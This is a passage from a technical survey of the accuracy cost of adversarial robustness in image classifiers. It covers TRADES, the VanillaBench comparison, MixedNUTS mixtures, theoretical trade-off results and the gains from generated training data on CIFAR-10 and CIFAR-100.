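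The leading network's natural error is only 1.1 points above that of the standard network in the table, but this comparison may understate the trade-off. The standard network is much smaller and was trained without the 300 million synthetic images used for the leading one. With the same size and data, a standard network might well be more accurate.

### The TRADES loss

Ordinary PGD training minimizes the loss on perturbed images only, so the developer cannot weigh the two kinds of error separately. TRADES has a term for each, with a smooth substitute in place of the error itself. For several classes, the objective is

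min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ Δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ],

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes the largest change in the probabilities that the attacker can cause. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.)

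Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the perturbed one. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With β = 1, the second term is about twice as large as the first. With β = 6, it is about 1.36, nearly 13 times as large, so training will mostly favor stable answers.

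The second term doesn't contain the label y, so developers can compute it on unlabelled images, but the term also rewards the network for giving a stable wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also had to change the attack slightly, starting PGD from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. At the original image the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.

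An example from the TRADES paper shows the two extremes of the trade-off. A line is divided into intervals of length ε, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. Training with TRADES gives a classifier that approaches the perfect one as β goes to zero and the constant one as β grows.

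### What β buys

On real images the change is more gradual. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Five of the results were:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

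As β rises from 0.1 to 1, the model gains about 4.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. The gain falls to 1.6 points between β = 1 and 3, and to less than half a point between 3 and 5. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is β = 6, which Zhang and colleagues recommended and *SORA* (2026) still uses. For a ResNet-18, this is probably well past the point where a developer who values the two accuracies equally would stop raising β. A larger network gains more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. On WideResNet-34-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%, a gain of two points for each point lost.

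Raising the perturbation budget used in training can have much the same effect as switching to TRADES. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them all at 8/255 with AutoAttack and a further attack. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 gave 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy. Raising the training budget to 9.6/255 gave 83.60% and 51.81%, close to the 82.74% and 51.91% of TRADES. The clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training varied by about 1.2 points between runs, so the small differences mean little. With 500,000 unlabelled images added, TRADES had a slightly larger lead in robust accuracy, at 59.45% against 58.77%.

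A new method can therefore appear to improve robustness when it has only moved to another point on an existing trade-off curve. To rule this out, its developers must also vary β or the training budget for the older method and show that no setting matches the new method on both clean and robust accuracy. They must also train both methods themselves, because curves from different studies may not be comparable. For example, with β = 0.2, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 89.56% clean accuracy and 37.71% accuracy under PGD, while Hou and Liu got 91.49% and 3.31% with what appears to be the same setting.

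### VanillaBench

Few researchers have the resources to retrain every network on a leaderboard. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, instead uses published results to estimate how much accuracy robust networks lose ("vanilla" here means standard training). It covers 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards and compares each with several references, including a standard network with the same architecture and the best and median standard networks on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The table gives the mean drop in accuracy in percentage points.

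| Leaderboard | Networks | Cost against best | Against median | Against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The measured loss in accuracy can double depending on which standard network is used for comparison. On ImageNet the loss is 17.9 points against the best standard network and 8.5 against one with the same architecture. The first figure is relevant to a company choosing a classifier, since it could deploy the best one available. But that figure also includes differences in design and training data, so the second is a better measure of the effect of adversarial training. Even the most robust networks are less accurate, with the top ten on each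 leaderboard on average 5.9 points behind the best standard network on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

Reliance on proxies seriously weakens the matched figures. Bunzel found a match for 184 networks, but 94 of the matches are proxies, meaning similar architectures with a known accuracy. WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for robust networks, has no published standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so *VanillaBench* uses the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would have been more accurate, this understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Compared with that proxy, the top network on the ℓ2 leaderboard, with 95.51%, appears to have gained 0.17 points from adversarial training.

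On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to have caused an error. Bunzel puts the leading network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match, which implies 95.34% for the match. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. The largest matched gap on this leaderboard is 34.48 points, for a WideResNet-70-16 that RobustBench lists at 60.86%, and it implies the same 95.34% for the match. *VanillaBench* gives WideResNet-28-10 a standard accuracy of 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore too high. The 14.0-point gap for exact matches is more reliable, although only ten networks have an exact match.

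Differences in data probably bias the results the other way. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks under the ℓ∞ budget used extra data, and others used synthetic images, while their matches come from ordinary training. The extra data raise the robust networks' clean accuracy, which makes the drop from standard training look smaller. This may be why the exact matches on CIFAR-100 show a drop of 14.0 points, while Hou and Liu, who used the same data for both kinds of training, found 18 to 20. On ImageNet, Bunzel used the original standard weights for each architecture rather than newer ones from an improved training recipe, which also makes the drop look smaller.

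Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One caption states that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The captions are probably wrong, because the tables agree with RobustBench.

### Combining a standard and a robust network

A developer can also recover some clean accuracy without training a new network. A mixed classifier runs a standard and a robust network on the same image and averages their class probabilities:

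p_mix = (1 − α)·p_std + α·p_rob,

where α is at least ½. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, first replace the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. Suppose it chooses class s, while the robust network chooses class r. The mixture then chooses r if α·p_r is greater than (1 − α) + α·p_s, or equivalently if

p_r − p_s > (1 − α)/α,

where both probabilities come from the robust network. With α = 0.6, the robust network needs a lead of about 0.67. If it gives r 90% and s 5%, its answer stands. If it gives them 40% and 35%, the standard network's answer replaces it.

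This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. An attacker can easily fool the standard network, but that doesn't change the result as long as the robust network is right by a wide enough margin. On clean images, the standard network can correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes. Bai and colleagues widen this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's scores so that small margins shrink and large ones grow. They choose the transformation's three parameters, along with α, by attacking a small set of images and then trying 512 combinations.

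These are the results on CIFAR-10, again in percent:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part | 98.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 98.50 |
| Robust part | 93.27 | 71.07 | 6.73 | 22.20 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 4.81 | 25.48 |

Mixing lowers the natural error by 1.9 points and raises the boundary error by 3.3, so the robust error rises by 1.4. Most of the new boundary errors are on images that the robust network already misclassified without an attack, and the mixture misclassifies them only under attack. The trade-off is even more favorable on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy for the robust network alone, and 83.08% and 41.80% for the mixture.

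MixedNUTS therefore closes about 37% of the gap in clean accuracy between its robust and standard parts on CIFAR-10, and about half on CIFAR-100, while losing roughly one percentage point of robust accuracy. Many of a robust network's mistakes on clean images evidently don't contribute to its robustness. This doesn't show that a single network could do as well. The mixture has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 267.2 million for the robust part, and needs about 25% more computation per image. Its standard part was also trained on large additional datasets. Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network of the same size as a mixture and saw no improvement over a smaller one, but they kept the smaller network's training settings, which may not have suited the larger one.

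Converting the standard network's output to ones and zeros masks its gradient, so Bai and colleagues attacked the mixture through a smooth substitute that also bypassed most of the transformation. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.97% when the attack had to follow the transformation's gradient and 41.80% with the bypass. Square Attack then found no further errors.

An earlier method, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), trains a third network to control the mixing. RobustBench lists it at 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it is 1.7 points less robust than MixedNUTS at almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy of 85.21% is higher than that of MixedNUTS, but its robust accuracy of 38.72% is lower.

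### What a fair report contains

A developer who wants to show the real cost of a defence should report:

- the clean accuracy of the same architecture after standard training on the same data, including any synthetic images, with the variation between runs for both networks
- clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several budgets, all from one classifier whose settings do not depend on whether an attack is under way
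- a curve over β or the training budget for the new method and for a well-tuned older one, so that readers can compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy
- robust accuracy under the strongest known attack, including one adapted to any unusual component
- the number of parameters and the computation per image, especially for a mixture.

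## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Nobody has shown that robustness must cost accuracy on photographs, but nobody has trained a network that clearly avoids the cost either. Recent robust networks are closer to standard accuracy than early ones, according to *VanillaBench*, but a gap remains. To close it, developers need four things:

- A classifier that is both accurate and robust has to exist.
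- Their network has to be able to represent it.
- The training data have to be sufficient to single it out.
- The training method has to find it.

A failure at any of these points would lower clean accuracy in much the same way. Researchers who disagree about whether the loss is "inherent" are often talking about different points.

### A task with no accurate and robust classifier

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task in which the loss is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and each input has two kinds of feature:

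- The reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, a single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label. This changes the mean of the average to −0.3y, and its sign is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same budget cannot reverse the sign of x₁, because that takes a change of at least 1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

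Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help much. The best possible classifier for clean data weights every feature by how informative it is and reaches 99.95% accuracy, but this attack reduces that to about 0.6%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at any budget of 2η or more is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ.

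With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only x₁ achieves.

In the proof, a shift of 2η makes the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input, and the reverse. On 5% of clean inputs, x₁ has the wrong sign and conflicts with the weak features, which come from the correct class's distribution. After the attack, x₁ conflicts with the weak features on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these attacked inputs from the clean conflicting ones, but the correct answer is now the opposite, so its accuracy on the attacked inputs equals its error rate on the clean conflicting ones. If a classifier has 99% clean accuracy, then even if all its errors fall in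 the conflicting 5%, it gets only a fifth of that group wrong. Under attack, it therefore gets only a fifth of the 95% right, or 19%.

More data can't change this result, since it holds for every classifier, including one chosen with full knowledge of the probabilities. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a newer result of the same kind for simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. Outside one special case, adversarial training at any positive budget lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

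Tsipras and colleagues found some of the same behaviour on real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a correlation threshold that depended on the perturbation budget. A classifier given standard training on only the most correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. The weakly correlated pixels behave like the fragile but useful features that Ilyas and colleagues later found in photographs.

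Leaving clean images out of training explains only part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, still below the 92.20% from standard training. Robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

The theorem depends on classes that overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the classes in image datasets do not. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances they found:

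| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Twice the budget they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broad ones, such as dogs and birds. For the last two datasets, Yang and colleagues left out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) found the same distance for CIFAR-10, 0.212 or 54/255, in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*.

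An attacker can move each of two images towards the other by up to the budget, so the images stay distinguishable if they are more than twice the budget apart. For CIFAR-10, twice the budget is 16/255, less than a third of the measured distance. The measured distance for MNIST is also more than twice its more common budget of 0.3.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists whenever classes have this kind of separation. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. The classifier's scores also change gradually, by at most 1/r per unit of distance.

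However, the classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. If the classifier uses just the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. The measurements show that no test image is very close to a training image of the wrong class, but a test image's closest training image could still be from the wrong class.

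Separation in a sample is also weaker evidence than it looks, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' own task would be separated too. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from the example above, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 2 apart, while separation at a budget of 0.6 requires a distance of only 1.2. With 3,072 weak features, each weakened so that their average is equally accurate, the closest pair would be about 3.8 apart and the required distance only 0.22. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of thousands of differences, so it is large for almost any two inputs, whether or not their classes overlap. Each of these samples would therefore have a perfect robust classifier, even though the theorem rules one out for new data.

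Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, since similar images from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. They still conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic, which assumes that the samples represent everything the classes contain.

Human vision is perhaps better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognize objects despite small changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a good robust classifier exists, but not that one can be as accurate as the best standard network.

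### How far does the ideal boundary move?

Even if some loss is unavoidable, it may be small. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues bounded it for two-class problems, measuring distance from the Bayes classifier rather than accuracy. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable label at every input. Within any bounded region, the best robust classifier's distance from it is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the budget, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved in general.

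The loss of accuracy can be small, even in a simple case. Suppose two classes lie on a line and follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1, and 60% of the data come from the first class. The Bayes boundary is at 0.203. For a budget of 0.1, the best robust boundary is at 0.225, and moving the boundary there lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. For a budget of 0.5, the best robust boundary is at 0.405 and the loss is about half a percentage point. The loss is small because inputs close to the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to have either label.

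This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which requires a budget at least twice as large as the weak features' average lean towards the label. With a budget of 0.1 in their example, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time. The new bound also requires the class probabilities to vary continuously and to cross at a definite rate at the boundary, and it assumes the developer can choose any classifier.

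For photographs, the bound is too loose to settle the question. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, the product of the two is about 96, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is tiny, the boundary could move anywhere without violating the bound. Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite samples, but they need at least about ε^(−1.5d) samples in d dimensions. At a budget of 8/255, that is about 10⁴⁵ images even if photographs vary in only 20 dimensions.

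### Would a more complex classifier be enough?

A robust classifier might exist but be too complex for the kind of network that developers train. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two tasks in which this happens.

In the first, every feature is weak. Each equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.5. With 10,000 features, their sum is typically about 200 toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. But the attacker can move the sum by up to 5,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a substantial error rate under attack, however many features there are. A classifier that first rounds each feature to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, undoes the attack completely and keeps its accuracy. Rounding would not work in the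 task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak features vary continuously.

In the second task, most of the input is a hard puzzle, and one number reveals the answer. A standard classifier reads this number. The number is small enough for the attacker to erase, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle, which can take exponentially more computation. Nakkiran admits that such extreme puzzles are unlikely in nature, but for accuracy to suffer, the robust classifier only has to be too complex for the networks in use.

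This explanation fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks benefit more from adversarial training. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) doubt that it is complete, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Yang and colleagues' results support this doubt. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly, and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network could therefore represent a function that was accurate and robust on the training images, and the optimizer found one. A function that also works on new images may still need a larger network.

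### Can correct extra data make a classifier worse?

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to limited training data. They show that adding correctly labeled examples, as adversarial training does with perturbed images, can raise the error on ordinary inputs even when a perfect linear rule exists and the labels contain no noise.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). Many rules fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct value of 1.1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.55, 0.55, 1), because the learner splits the 1.1 equally between the first two weights. The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is wrong by 0.45 instead of 0.1. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in the test data, with a variance of 10 against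 1, the mean squared error rises from 1.10 to 2.23. With enough further examples, only the true weights would fit, and the error would disappear.

Many different functions can also fit a deep network's training data, so something similar could happen in adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the reverse, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few images and reduced it with many. Both findings could hold for different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for a weak attacker in a simple model, the loss of accuracy first grows and then shrinks to zero as the data increase.

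According to *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), standard and adversarial training converge to the same classifier with unlimited data if no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most probable label does change within the budget, so the loss remains. For photographs that people can still recognize after the attack, it seems reasonable to assume that the label stays the same, in which case the gap would eventually disappear, but nobody can check this for every image.

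To reduce the loss, Raghunathan and colleagues use robust self-training. A standard network labels extra unlabelled images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original data. They prove that in linear regression with no noise and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never gives a higher clean error than the standard rule, and that its robust error is equally low. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images in this way raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network reached 96.4% clean accuracy with the extra images, so the loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6.

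Limited data could force a compromise between clean and robust accuracy even with the best possible method. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how fast clean and robust error can approach their lowest possible values as the data increase, in the worst case over a family of tasks. For a certain range of budgets, no method can achieve the fastest possible rate for both. Schmidt and colleagues had already proved that, in a simple model, robust classification needs far more data than ordinary classification.

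### Does training aim at the right target?

Training can fail even when the data are sufficient. Nakkiran cites a task constructed by Bubeck and colleagues for which no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. To explain the loss of accuracy in image networks, researchers have mostly looked at the adversarial training objective rather than at such computational limits.

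Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the loss of accuracy to the usual training objective, which pushes the network's output to be too constant around each image. The objective compares the network's probabilities on a perturbed image with the true probabilities for the original. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 90%, and a slightly blurrier version within the perturbation budget is a cat with probability 70%. A network that gives exactly these probabilities is completely right, but it is still penalised on the second image, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.12. Training therefore pushes it to give 90% for both. Requiring constancy around every possible input would be worse still. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that one label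 would then spread across the whole connected input space, because every input would have to share its label with all its neighbours.

Pang and colleagues instead use the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the network's probabilities on each perturbed image with the true probabilities for that same image. The true probabilities have zero error under SCORE, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are compatible by definition. On a one-dimensional task with 60,000 training examples, a network trained with SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained with the usual error did not.

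Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs. Pang and colleagues prove that if a true distance measure replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the new error exceeds the usual one by at most a constant that does not depend on the network. In practice, they therefore keep the usual objective and replace the divergence with a squared error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full version of this change raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. With PGD training, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2. These gains are useful and need no extra computation, but they recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains with limited data.

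Their definition also assumes an answer to whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. When they test the labels rather than the probabilities, they assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, which makes their measure identical to ordinary robust accuracy. Without this assumption, the new measure would count the best clean classifier in the task of Tsipras and colleagues as perfectly robust, because a shifted input is more likely to belong to the other class. But for a developer who wants to recover the original label, the attack would still succeed.

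Wang and colleagues also think that adversarial training requires too much constancy, but they look at the layers inside the network. In *Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, they argue that a network's internal response to an image should be allowed to change as the perturbation grows, provided the label stays the same. Ideally, halving a perturbation would halve the change in every layer.

One experiment examined boundary samples, which are training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies when they are perturbed with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the perturbations on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable weak perturbation raised clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

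Their method therefore uses a fixed, reduced perturbation for boundary samples and adds a penalty to the loss. To compute the penalty, it makes two versions of each image, for example with different crops, finds an adversarial example for each, and blends the two examples. The penalty is small if the network's output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the two unperturbed versions. The table compares the basic method with PGD training, listing clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

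| Dataset and network | PGD training | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

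Robust accuracy rises by 0.5 to 1.3 points in every row, and clean accuracy rises by up to two points or stays about the same. The method improves modestly on PGD training, but most of the accuracy gap with standard training remains.

The gains don't show that misaligned internal responses cause the loss. The result of the experiment on boundary samples has a simpler explanation. If a tenth of the perturbation budget is enough to make the model misclassify an image, the model will probably misclassify it under the full budget too, so training on the image's worst perturbation may distort the boundary without making the image any harder to misclassify.

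## How far do more data, larger models and more computing power help?

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% in 2017 to 75% in 2025, mostly because developers trained larger networks on far more images. Each further point now takes much more computation, and some of the remaining errors are on images that people also misread after the attack.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

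Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that one example can be enough to learn a task accurately but far from enough to learn it robustly. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean yθ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The learner doesn't know θ, a vector of length √d. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

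With high probability, a linear classifier with weights w = yx, computed from one labelled example, misclassifies at most 1% of new inputs. Averaging yx over a constant times ε²√d examples brings the robust error down to 1% at a fixed ℓ∞ budget ε. No other method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half when σ is at its largest, which is about as bad as always giving the same answer.

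A numerical example shows where the gap comes from. Let d = 3,072 and σ = 4, and let every entry of θ be +1 or −1. With one training example, each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise of typical size 4. On a new input these errors mostly cancel. The score favours the correct class by about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 914, so the classifier is right 99.96% of the time. An attacker who can change each entry of the input by up to 0.5 can make the errors add up, which lowers the score by 0.5‖w‖₁, or about 5,050. Accuracy falls to between 1% and 2%. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 1.3. The same attack then lowers the score by about 2,010, and the classifier is still right on more than 99% of inputs.

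How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 does not. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, and adding this rounding step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. On CIFAR-10, where rounding would destroy the picture, an adversarially trained network reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

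Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in similar models, extra data can at first increase the loss of clean accuracy rather than reduce it.

### From extra photographs to generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and labelling more takes work. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that much of the extra data does not need labels, because developers can make a network's answers more stable under attack without knowing the correct answers. The second term of TRADES does this too.

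These RobustBench entries show how the CIFAR-10 results improved as the training data grew:

| Year | Added training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
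| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks and training settings changed too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A better comparison uses three WideResNet-70-16 networks from 2020 and 2021. The one trained without extra images has 57.14% robust accuracy, the one with extra photographs 65.87%, and the one with generated images 66.10%. The quality of the generated images seems to matter as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an older generator has 63.38% robust accuracy, while one trained with 20 million from a newer generator has 67.31%.

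The newer generators are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. It is surprising that the generated images help, because developers typically train the generator for these experiments on the same 50,000 photographs that the classifier already has.

Generated images likely help adversarial training by reducing robust overfitting. With millions of them, the classifier rarely sees the same image twice, so it has to rely on features that also work on new images. The generator has to capture what the real photographs have in common, or the classifier would learn from unrealistic pictures.

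Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on different mixes of photographs and generated images. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with photographs alone, 71.29% with an equal mix, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with generated images alone. Once the generator has been trained on the photographs, also training the classifier on them adds almost nothing to its robust accuracy.

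A diffusion model can help even without generating images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a term to the training loss that pushes a classifier's internal response to a perturbed image towards the diffusion model's response to the original image with a little noise added. When training used only the CIFAR-10 photographs, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%.

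To test whether any network trained on noisy images would work, one experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% with the diffusion model and 63.35% without the extra term. A network therefore seems to learn features from generating images that it does not learn from classifying them.

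Certified networks also benefit from more data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to limit how fast their output can change, reports that training on generated images raised certified accuracy by up to eight points. It cites a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points. If this continued, twenty more points would require sixteen times as many images.

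### Newer results on CIFAR-10

In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* still described the 2024 network's 74% as the state of the art for robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues had already reported a slightly higher figure, which is not on the leaderboard. Their largest vision transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They trained it on 50 million generated images, a sixth as many as the 2024 network used, but for much longer than usual.

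Their smaller experiments show what the longer training and the larger network each added:

| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading network on RobustBench. Clean accuracy improved much more than robust accuracy.

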